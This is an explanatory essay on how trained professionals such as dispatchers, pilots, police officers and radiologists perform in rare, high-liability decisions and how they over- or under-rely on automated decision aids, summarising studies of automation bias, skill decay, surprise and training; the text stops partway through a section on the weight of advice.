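# Trained judgement and automated advice in rare, high-liability decisions

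## What makes a rare, high-liability decision different?

A rare, high-liability decision is one that a professional seldom faces and that brings grave harm and legal consequences if it goes wrong. An emergency dispatcher faces one when a caller reports that somebody has collapsed. The dispatcher cannot see the patient and has about a minute to tell from a stranger's words whether the heart has stopped. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* set minimum standards for American call centres. On the median call, the dispatcher should recognise a cardiac arrest within 90 seconds and have the caller pressing on the patient's chest within 150. To recognise an arrest, the dispatcher relies mainly on asking whether the patient is conscious and breathing normally.

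Failing to resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest does far more harm than giving chest compressions to somebody who doesn't need them. Without quick resuscitation, the patient dies. Compressions on somebody whose heart is still beating cause injury in about one case in 50, and all the recorded injuries were to the chest wall. Some centres have still withheld telephone instructions, partly for fear of lawsuits, although the American Heart Association knew of no lawsuits over such instructions and thought that withholding them carried the greater legal risk.

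Cardiac arrest calls make up a small part of a dispatcher's work. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a program in Copenhagen that alerts dispatchers to a likely arrest. Of 169,049 calls, 1,110 (0.7%) concerned a confirmed arrest. This share is the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases that pass through the aid. An event with a low base rate can still be familiar to some people. The centre as a whole received those 1,110 calls over 16 months, which is more than two a day. People who train police officers and firefighters are most concerned with a separate measure, how often one person meets the event in a career.

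### Graham's grid

Gordon Graham, a lawyer and former California highway patrol officer who lectures on risk, sorts tasks into four boxes by risk and frequency. Security Magazine's *Measuring the Risk in High–Low Frequency Tasks* (2012) reports his reasoning from one of those lectures. Graham argues that people rarely err in things they do often, because the brain searches past experience for a match and repeats what worked. A rare task offers no such "memory markers". Mistakes in rare tasks hardly matter when the risk is low, so Graham worries about the rare tasks that carry high risk.

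Graham first saw the grid in 1975, and in 1980 he split its box for rare, risky tasks in two. Some of these tasks leave time to think, and he advises using nearly all of it: "If you have a minute, take 59 seconds!" Others demand immediate action. In *Why things go right and why things go wrong*, Graham calls this non-discretionary time, and the tasks that fall into it "core critical tasks". In *Every Day Is a "Core Critical Task" Training Day*, he says any job has fewer than 15 of them, and his examples include vehicle pursuits, chemical spills, CPR and the decision whether to shoot. He estimates that they take up less than one shift in a 30-year career.

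New equipment can put experienced people back in the high-risk, low-frequency category. Graham recalls in *High-Risk, Low-Frequency Events in Public Safety* that unintentional discharges increased when American police forces replaced revolvers with semi-automatic pistols in the 1980s. An automated aid is also new equipment, so by the same reasoning its users start as beginners in handling it, however well they know the job.

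All this is a trainer's scheme, not an experimental finding. Graham gives no error rates for the four boxes and cites no study, and the article with the one-shift estimate also promotes daily training bulletins from Lexipol, the company he co-founded. Much of his case rests on past tragedies, which show where harm occurred but not how many times people did the same task safely. The line between discretionary and non-discretionary time is also less clear than the grid suggests. CPR is on the list of tasks with no time to think, yet a dispatcher has time for two questions and perhaps a third. Still, the division is useful for thinking about automated advice, because a person in non-discretionary time has little chance to check it.

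### What an aid can do

A decision aid is any automated system that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the final decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. Its stages are gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out, and a decision aid does not perform the last of these.

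The Copenhagen program only shows an alert on the dispatcher's screen, and the dispatcher works out what to do. Software that reads an electrocardiogram gives the doctor a diagnosis, such as "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm). The collision-avoidance system in an airliner recommends an action, either a climb or a descent.

The airliner's system gives two kinds of message, and *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) sets out their timing. A traffic advisory comes between 20 and 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, warning the crew to get ready and helping them look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory comes between 15 and 35 seconds before that point and directs them to manoeuvre. The resolution advisory is a command display, which tells the crew what to do, while the screen that plots nearby traffic is a status display, which shows what is happening.

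Pilots have little freedom to disregard a collision-avoidance advisory. ICAO (2022), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, tells them to follow it even when an air traffic controller gives a conflicting instruction. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air-traffic organisation, allows an exception only if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and notes that a pilot cannot tell in real time whether an advisory is false. So letting the person keep the final decision can give a pilot with 15 seconds far less discretion than a doctor with an hour.

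### The names of the errors

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an example from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, with a strength that appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their actions.

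In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that people can make when using an automated aid. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software. A commission error is following wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs.

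Under-reliance means ignoring or overruling an aid that is right. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data to check how pilots responded to resolution advisories, and classed only 38% of the advisories as followed. The share improved markedly by 12 seconds after the advisory, so some pilots were slow rather than unwilling, but pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse".

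Trust calibration means relying on an aid as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. An intensive-care doctor whose trust is well calibrated would act fast on an alert for the kind of patient where it is usually right, and check more carefully when the patient is unusual. Lee and See describe calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, where a mismatch is either overtrust or distrust. They add a finer requirement, called resolution, that trust should change when capability changes. Someone who trusts an aid moderately in both easy and hard cases may be well calibrated on average and still rely on it too much in every hard case.

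Trust is an attitude, though, and reliance is something people do. Researchers therefore tend to study calibration through behaviour: as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains, they typically vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure how much its users rely on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) goes case by case, comparing a person's judgement before the advice with the judgement after it. (The paper's own term for under-reliance is "incorrect self-reliance".)

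| Person's initial judgement | Aid's advice | Person keeps the judgement | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the aid |

Some experiments measure reliance by comparing a person's initial judgement with their decision after seeing an aid's advice. If the person and the aid agree from the start, this comparison can't show whether the person relied on the aid. A pilot who must respond immediately may also never form a judgement apart from the advisory, which limits what these experiments can show about emergencies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of them had participants make decisions in more than one step, and 20 used novices. The tasks came mostly from education,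 business and leisure.

### Why rarity cuts twice

A professional facing a rare event has had little practice with it. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 studies from realistic cockpit simulators in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots failed to notice 48% of the events that were the first surprise of the experiment, and 29% of those that came after an earlier failure had already warned them that something could go wrong.

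The gap came from events outside the window, where pilots missed 50% in the first-surprise studies and 23% in the others. For events on the instrument panel, they missed 41% in both groups. More of the first-surprise studies also used a guidance display that draws pilots' eyes down into the cockpit, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison supports Graham's intuition that people do worse when they have no reason to expect an event, but it covers only whether pilots noticed the event, not whether they would have known what to do next.

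An aid can reduce practice further if it takes over the ordinary cases that people rely on to maintain their skills. Losing a skill by letting an aid do the work is called deskilling.

Rarity also leaves the professional with little experience of the aid failing in the event. Suppose that an aid is right in 99% of such events and that a professional meets 20 of them in a career. If one failure has no bearing on the next, the chance that the aid is right all 20 times is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

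0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

About four professionals in five would retire without ever seeing the aid fail. They could infer little from this clean record, because an aid that is right only 90% of the time would also make no errors in 20 events for about one professional in eight (0.9^20 is about 0.12). A professional would need to meet 69 such events, more than three careers' worth, to have an even chance of seeing the better aid fail at least once.

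The 82% figure assumes that failures are independent. Where an aid fails repeatedly on one kind of case, the failures are concentrated among the few people who get that kind of case, and the share who never see one is higher. An organisation with 1,000 such professionals would expect about 200 failures over their careers, enough to learn a great deal from if somebody collects the reports. The person using the aid has only their own record of successes, most of them probably from routine cases. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes one function or mode of a system from another, and it is hard to see how anyone could acquire it for a function they have encountered only a handful of times.

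False alarms push people the other way, towards dismissing alerts. At the Copenhagen base rate of 0.7%, 70 of every 10,000 calls are cardiac arrests. An imaginary aid that flags 99% of arrests and 2% of all other calls would flag 69 of those 70, along with about 199 of the other 9,930. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true, would be 69 out of 268, or about 26%. A dispatcher using this aid would hardly ever see it miss an arrest, and so may stop listening for arrests it does not flag. But roughly three in four alerts would be false, so the dispatcher may also dismiss the next true one.

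The professional can thus err by following the aid when it is wrong or by overruling it when it is right. Telling professionals to trust the aid more will reduce the second error but increase the first, and telling them to be more sceptical will do the reverse, unless they also get better at telling good advice from bad. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. A dispatcher who acts on a false alert of cardiac arrest exposes someone to a small risk of chest injury, while one who dismisses a true alert may let the patient die. A police officer who shoots because of a false alert, however, may kill someone.

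## How good is trained judgement in an event seldom met?

Whether it is wise for a professional to follow an aid depends partly on how often they would be right without it. For rare events, a person's record is too short to show this. The evidence comes mostly from interviews with veterans and from simulators, and the interviews make professionals' judgement look better than the simulators do.

### How fire commanders decide

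In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein, with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, studied how fire commanders choose a course of action when they have no time to compare several. They interviewed 26 commanders, who had 23 years' experience on average, and examined 156 of their decisions. In more than 80% of these, the commanders recognised the kind of fire they were facing and knew from that what to do, without choosing between options. Klein had expected them to narrow the choice to two options.

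Klein built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. A commander recognises the scene as a familiar type. That recognition gives the commander cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next, a sense of what is achievable and an action that usually works. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action in this building. If it seems to work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and if no adjustment helps, moves on to the next most typical action. The commander stops searching at the first action that will do, whether or not a better one exists.

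The expectation matters most when the fire is unusual. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led a crew into a house with what looked like a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect, the room was too hot and the fire was strangely quiet. He knew kitchen fires well enough to tell that this was not behaving like one, and he ordered everybody out without knowing what was wrong. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement beneath them. Experience of ordinary cases can thus help in a rare one, at least by letting people notice that something does not fit.

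The model has spread well beyond firefighting. *An evidence-based approach to critical incident scenario development* (Jenkins, Semple and Bennell) names it among the foundations of a method for designing police training. The model describes how experienced people decide, but Klein's interviews could not show how often they are right, because the commanders were recalling memorable incidents. Someone who matches a fire to the wrong type will decide as quickly as someone who matches it correctly, and may feel just as sure.

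### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) he and Gary Klein reported that they mostly agreed. A skilled person's intuition, they concluded, deserves trust if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, meaning that observable cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those relationships. Fires follow physical laws, and a commander can see the result of an order within minutes. Long-range political events are too irregular for any amount of practice to help.

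Confidence does not show that these conditions were met, because people also feel sure of intuitions they had no chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein added that expertise can be "fractionated", meaning that a professional may be skilled in some parts of a job but not in others, and may not know which parts are which.

A rare event can follow a regular pattern, but professionals lack practice in dealing with it. An aircraft that loses an engine, for example, swings towards the dead engine every time. Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023), in *A Cognitive View of Policing*, counted 20 incidents of lethal force in a year among 2,070 Chicago officers, or about one for every hundred years of service, which is too few for anyone to learn from feedback. Even those who do meet the event may get little feedback, since an officer who holds fire seldom finds out what would have happened otherwise.

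Too little experience can also lead to no decision at all. *Training to improve emergency management decision-making* (McLennan, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes "decision inertia", in which commanders keep deliberating between bad options until it is too late to act. This is likely where no standard procedure applies, and where people have met too few such events to build expert knowledge.

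Simulation is the obvious way to give people practice at rare events. A pilot can deal with more engine failures in one afternoon in a simulator than in a whole career, and an instructor can give feedback on each. Simulation is popular, but whether it produces sound judgement is less certain. McLennan and colleagues reviewed 95 papers on training for emergency decisions and found no studies that evaluated workshop exercises or tactical decision games (short scenario games for small groups) in that field. Trainees also learn whatever patterns are present in the simulation, including some that real emergencies lack. For instance, a drill usually starts on schedule, and the trainee usually knows which drill it is.

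### Pilots who know what is coming

Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how much this matters in an experiment published in 2013. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots emergencies from their regular training in a realistic simulator. According to Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, the pilots were nine captains and nine first officers, and the emergencies were a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies came as they did in training. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways. Some did not recognise what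 was happening. Geven's explanation was that drills let pilots practise the response but not the recognition, on which everything else in Klein's model depends.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Kinney points out that each pilot flew with a colleague who was in on the experiment and acted only on request, whereas real crews solve problems together. The experimenters had also told the pilots that the experiment was not a test of personal skill, which may have reduced their effort. An emergency in an unfamiliar form may also be harder to handle even when it is expected.

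Pilots did worse in another experiment. According to Kinney, Schroeder and colleagues (2014) trained pilots to recover from two kinds of stall until all of them were proficient. The pilots then flew an approach expecting some event later on, but a strong tailwind stalled the aircraft before then. Only 22% applied the correct recovery procedure, although they had just learned it. Nobody flew the same stall with a warning, so the experiment cannot show how much of the failure was due to surprise.

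*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) compared pilots' responses to expected and unexpected stalls. Twenty airline pilots practised recoveries and then met an identical stall twice, once with a warning and once without, in varying order. To mislead them before the unannounced stall, the experimenters said they were testing illusions of movement, and asked for a rating of motion sickness just as the stall began. The pilots followed the recovery procedure significantly less well when the stall surprised them. Kinney objects that the sickness question also distracted them, which may account for part of the effect. She also notes that the surprised pilots still recovered without losing much height, even though they departed from the procedure.

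Researchers have not settled why surprised pilots do worse. The pilots may fail to recognise the event, or the shock itself may disrupt their thinking. Researchers call a mismatch with expectations "surprise" and the bodily reaction to something sudden and threatening "startle". In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight scenarios while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even. The more startled they said they were, the more slowly they sorted, but surprise was not significantly associated with speed. Sorting speed is not a direct measure of how well they flew, however. In Kinney's experiment, general aviation pilots handled unexpected stalls and engine failures worse than expected ones. Yet those who performed poorly were no more aroused than the rest, and their eye movements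 during the unexpected stall suggested that they had not recognised the stall.

Startle can matter even when it is brief. Kinney cites older laboratory work in which people did worse at mental subtraction for 30 seconds after a startling stimulus, whereas a collision-avoidance system may give a pilot 15 seconds' warning.

General experience does not seem to help much either. McKinney and Davis (2003), also in Kinney's review, had experienced pilots rate US Air Force accident reports. Among the pilots in those reports, those with more flying hours had made better decisions in emergencies they had practised in full, but not in those with a new element. Casner's group also found no benefit from experience. Kinney suggests caution here because airline pilots all have so many hours that a few thousand more may make no measurable difference.

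### Practising the unexpected

If drills fail because they are predictable, less predictable drills should work better. An experiment in Delft compared predictable and unpredictable practice, using 20 airline pilots in a simulator that behaved like an unfamiliar light twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot spent about half an hour flying 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and practised the failures in blocks, with many exact repetitions. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong at the start of each pair of runs, and the type, timing and side of the failure varied, as did the wind.

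All 20 then flew from a different airport, where one engine slowly lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. At low speed the controls could no longer counter the uneven thrust, so to land, a pilot had to come in fast or use very little throttle. The pilots had to work this out, as they had not practised it. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the second group lost control in flight, and three responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

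That is a large difference for half an hour's practice, but the groups were small, and the test followed the same day, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasts. The varied practice was also harder, and pilots generally took longer to identify the failures during it. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem unrelated to the practice, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The pilots with varied practice had apparently learned how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust without getting better at handling surprises in general.

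European and American regulators now include startle and surprise in pilot training on recovering from a loss of control. The Delft results suggest that the choice of scenarios matters at least as much as surprise, since pilots benefited only when the new problem involved the same principles as those they had practised.

### Can police officers learn to look twice?

Police shooting shows a similar gap between training and real events. Jenkins and colleagues report that officers hit the target with about 85% of their shots in handgun qualification tests, but with only 15% to 35% in critical incidents. Hit rates have stayed much the same even as forces have spent considerably more time on firearms training. The figures come from different studies, and shooting at a person who moves and may shoot back is a harder task, so a failure to transfer skills doesn't explain the whole drop. Practice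 under stress seems to help, as Jenkins and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 37 studies in various fields in which training that exposes people to stress moderately improved performance.

Accuracy is of little use if the officer has misread the situation. Dube and colleagues designed a course to help Chicago officers avoid such mistakes. In one example from the course, an officer sees something glint in a shouting man's hand and takes it for a weapon, when it could be a phone or a bottle. The course takes 16 hours over four sessions, partly in the classroom and partly in a simulator. Officers learn to notice when a situation is putting them under strain, to catch themselves assuming the worst and to look for evidence against their first interpretation. In terms of Klein's model, the course is meant to stop officers settling on the first match.

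The trial randomly assigned 1,059 officers to the course and 1,011 to a comparison group that took other police training. Four months later, officers who took the course considered a wider range of explanations for what people in test scenes were doing. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), a summary from the research network to which Dube belongs, adds that in the simulator these officers were more likely to fire when somebody posed a direct threat, but did not fire more often overall. This finding bears on the worry that such a course would make officers hesitate.

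The researchers also used police records to see what happened on duty in the first four months:

| Per 1,000 officers per month | Comparison group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force | 38.1 | 29.3 |
| Discretionary arrests, such as for disorderly conduct | 36.9 | 28.4 |

Both fell by 23%. Trained officers were as active as the others on measures such as traffic stops and citations, and they took about half as many days off for injuries. The result for force is the less certain of the two, because it is significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. Results for America, which rates the evidence for public programmes, says the course has "some evidence" from a single study.

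At the comparison group's rate, an officer uses non-lethal force about once in 26 months, so the trial does cover events that are fairly rare for an individual officer. It cannot show whether the course affects the decision to shoot, because there were only 20 incidents of lethal force. If the course had cut lethal force by the same 23%, those incidents would have split into about nine in the trained group and eleven in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. Many discretionary arrests also leave an officer some time to think, which is when a habit of asking what else might be going on should help most.

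The effects weakened over the following year. For non-lethal force, the estimates for months five to twelve were no longer significant, but they were too imprecise to show whether or when the benefit ended completely. Dube and colleagues conclude that officers will need refresher courses.

### How fast rarely used skills fade

The best evidence on forgetting comes from resuscitation, because hospitals teach it to many staff who seldom perform it. Yang and colleagues (2012) reviewed 11 studies of health workers trained in advanced life support. Knowledge and skills declined within six months to a year, and skills declined faster. So a nurse may still pass a written test on chest compressions after losing the ability to do them well. Staff with clinical experience of resuscitation retained more.

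Anderson and colleagues (2019) tested how often hospital staff must practise CPR to stay good at it. They randomly assigned staff to practise on a manikin every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellent CPR, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the other groups, respectively. Excellent CPR meant that nearly all compressions had the right depth and rate, with full release. This standard was strict, and a patient may well benefit from compressions that fall short of it. Still, the skill fades long before the American Heart Association's two-year course certificates expire.

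Manual resuscitation is a physical skill, and judgement may fade at a different rate. There is some sign of the same problem in the cockpit, though. Landman and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots had substantial difficulty recovering from a stall unless they had just reviewed the procedure. (None of this is deskilling, since no aid had taken over the work.)

### The printed checklist

A card listing the steps is about the simplest aid for a person who forgets them, and any more elaborate aid ought to do better. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga and colleagues, 2013) tested checklists with 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals in 106 simulated crises, including cardiac arrest, severe allergic reactions and heavy bleeding. Each team handled some crises with a set of checklists and the others from memory, assigned at random. The teams missed 23%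 of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6% when they had the checklists.

Every team did better with the checklists. Each team worked both with and without them, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result. Even experienced operating-room staff missed 23% of critical steps when working from memory. However, counting completed steps favours checklists, and a simulation cannot show how many patients would have survived. The teams also knew that a crisis was coming, as Casner's pilots did in the routine drills, so they may have missed fewer steps than they would on an ordinary working day.

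A checklist helps only if it covers the problem and the user recognises the problem well enough to find the right page. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that "if-then" checklists cannot keep up with advanced aircraft, because the number of possible states grows faster than anyone can write procedures for them. Reading also takes time. A surgical team can have one member read aloud while the others work, but an officer facing a raised hand has no time to read a checklist.

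Training therefore helps most when people have recently practised the event in the form it takes. It can carry over to a new problem with the same underlying principles if the practice varied enough for trainees to learn those principles. It helps much less with recognising an event that comes without warning. An aid that only recalls the right steps does the same job as a printed card, which is cheap and works well when there is time to read it. An aid that could identify the event would help with what trained people do worst, and the fair comparison for it is with a pilot surprised by a stall.

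## How often do trained people follow wrong advice?

An aid that identifies emergencies will sometimes identify one wrongly, and the outcome then depends largely on whether its user notices. In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a NASA-funded study of 80 students, using eight short "flights" on a desktop simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into the red. An automated aid announced these events to half the students and told them what to do.

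Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. Anyone who glanced at the relevant part of the screen could therefore catch the mistake.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students whose results Skitka analysed followed all six, and only one followed none. On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, although it actually announced 94%.

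The students with the aid still did better overall:

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(Skitka gives no separate figure for how the unaided students handled the last six events, but the totals imply that they got practically all of them right.)

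The aid thus prevented about 11 mistakes per student and caused about six. That is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally harmful. If each mistake it caused did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each one it prevented, the students would have been better off without it. The benefit also depended on how often the aid was right. If it had failed on about 20 events instead of 12, and the students had behaved the same way, it would have caused about as many mistakes as it prevented.

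Skitka points out that the students with the aid were almost exactly as accurate as the aid itself, which was right on 88 events. People are usually kept in charge to catch the machine's mistakes, but these students caught too few to be noticeably more accurate than the aid alone. In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs who shared the monitoring made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, although the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do.

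These were students who had learned the task that day and had nothing at stake, unlike professionals, who know their instruments far better and have much more to lose.

### The engine fire that wasn't there

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published an experiment with airline pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. When the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. According to Aviation Today, a trade publication, the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire.

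The pilots who shut down the engine knew the right rule but did not apply it. In a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers do not support the defence that a pilot might reasonably act on a doubtful warning because an airliner can fly safely with one engine shut down, whereas a real fire may destroy it.

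When they described how they had decided, pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. A pilot who tells an investigator "I checked the temperature" may therefore be sincere and wrong. It also means that interviews will tend to underestimate how often people act on an alert alone. (Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it.)

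Each pilot in the experiment received one false fire message, so the results don't give a stable error rate. They do show that pilots with training and long experience can still make a commission error, even when the evidence against the advice is plainly visible.

Aviation Today mentions another study in which 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The article does not state whether shutting it down was a mistake, so these figures show only that the equipment changed what crews did.

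### Why people stop checking

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and attributed both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. Checking an aid takes time from other tasks, such as steering, that nobody else is doing. If the aid is nearly always right, skipping the check nearly always saves time without causing an error. Each success strengthens the habit, so the person is looking elsewhere when the aid fails.

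This account fits Skitka's students, who had a target to track, and it explains why their moderate distrust of the aid did not protect them. They could believe that the aid was wrong one time in five and still judge, at any given moment, that tracking the target was the better use of their attention. The account also allows for someone looking at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

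Skitka offered further explanations to Aviation Today: people avoid mental effort, make less effort when they share a task, and tend to obey authority, which they may grant to a computer. Her own data give some support to the second explanation, since students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, though, and students who had already stopped checking may have described the aid that way afterwards.

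*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary influence of advice on someone who is unsure, rather than deference to a computer.

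Wrong advice also seems to do more damage than missing advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. A control group worked without help. The others had an aid that was right on several trials in a row, which made them quicker and more accurate. It then failed without warning, giving some people no advice and others wrong advice. People who got no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell much more among those who got wrong advice.

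When an aid gives no advice, the person still has to make a diagnosis and may notice that they don't have one. Wrong advice supplies a diagnosis, so the person has less reason to look for one. Skitka's results are consistent with this, since students missed 41% of the events the aid didn't announce but followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

The run of perfect trials also matters, because it resembles the experience of a professional who has never seen the aid fail. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. By this analogy, the aids that help most when they are right should do the most harm when they first fail.

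### Radiologists, pathologists and software

Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2011), a review focused on healthcare, pooled clinical experiments and found that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If doctors without an aid would get 40 out of 100 difficult cases wrong, doctors given wrong advice would get about 50 wrong. This effect is much smaller than Skitka's, partly because it excludes errors that doctors would have made without the advice.

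One much-cited experiment produced far worse figures. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

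| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. According to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

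The effect of the wrong suggestions was probably smaller than the 60-percentage-point gap between the table's columns, though still large. Sánchez describes the gap as a fall, but the radiologists had suggestions in both columns. Right suggestions presumably raised the scores in the first column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone, and the 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest.

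Sánchez also describes a smaller experiment that includes the missing comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. These misses are omission errors by skilled readers on a task they do every day. However, the experimenters chose cases with unusually many AI errors, so the result shows how readers respond when the AI misses a cancer, not how often cancers are missed in practice.

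Experience gave stronger protection in another study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) in brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI wrongly marked harmless variations in the arteries that can look like a bulge. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With 30 readings in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect on the experts.

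This offers little reassurance about rare decisions. The very experienced radiologists had seen huge numbers of similar images, whereas a police officer or pilot with 25 years' service may have met the event once or never. For them, the figures for inexperienced readers may be the better guide.

### Right answers changed to wrong ones

A stricter measure of commission errors counts only cases where people changed a correct initial judgement to follow wrong advice. Researchers call such a change a negative consultation.

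Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues used this measure in pathology in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall. The rate of negative consultations was about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues had found in other branches of medicine.

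Nobody repeated the task without AI, though, and experts who estimate a percentage twice do not always give the same answer. A few of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency that happened to be in the direction of the AI's answer.

The experts had a time limit for half the images. The limit did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. In some earlier studies, people relied on automation more under time pressure, while in others they relied on it less.

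To measure influence on a continuous scale, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

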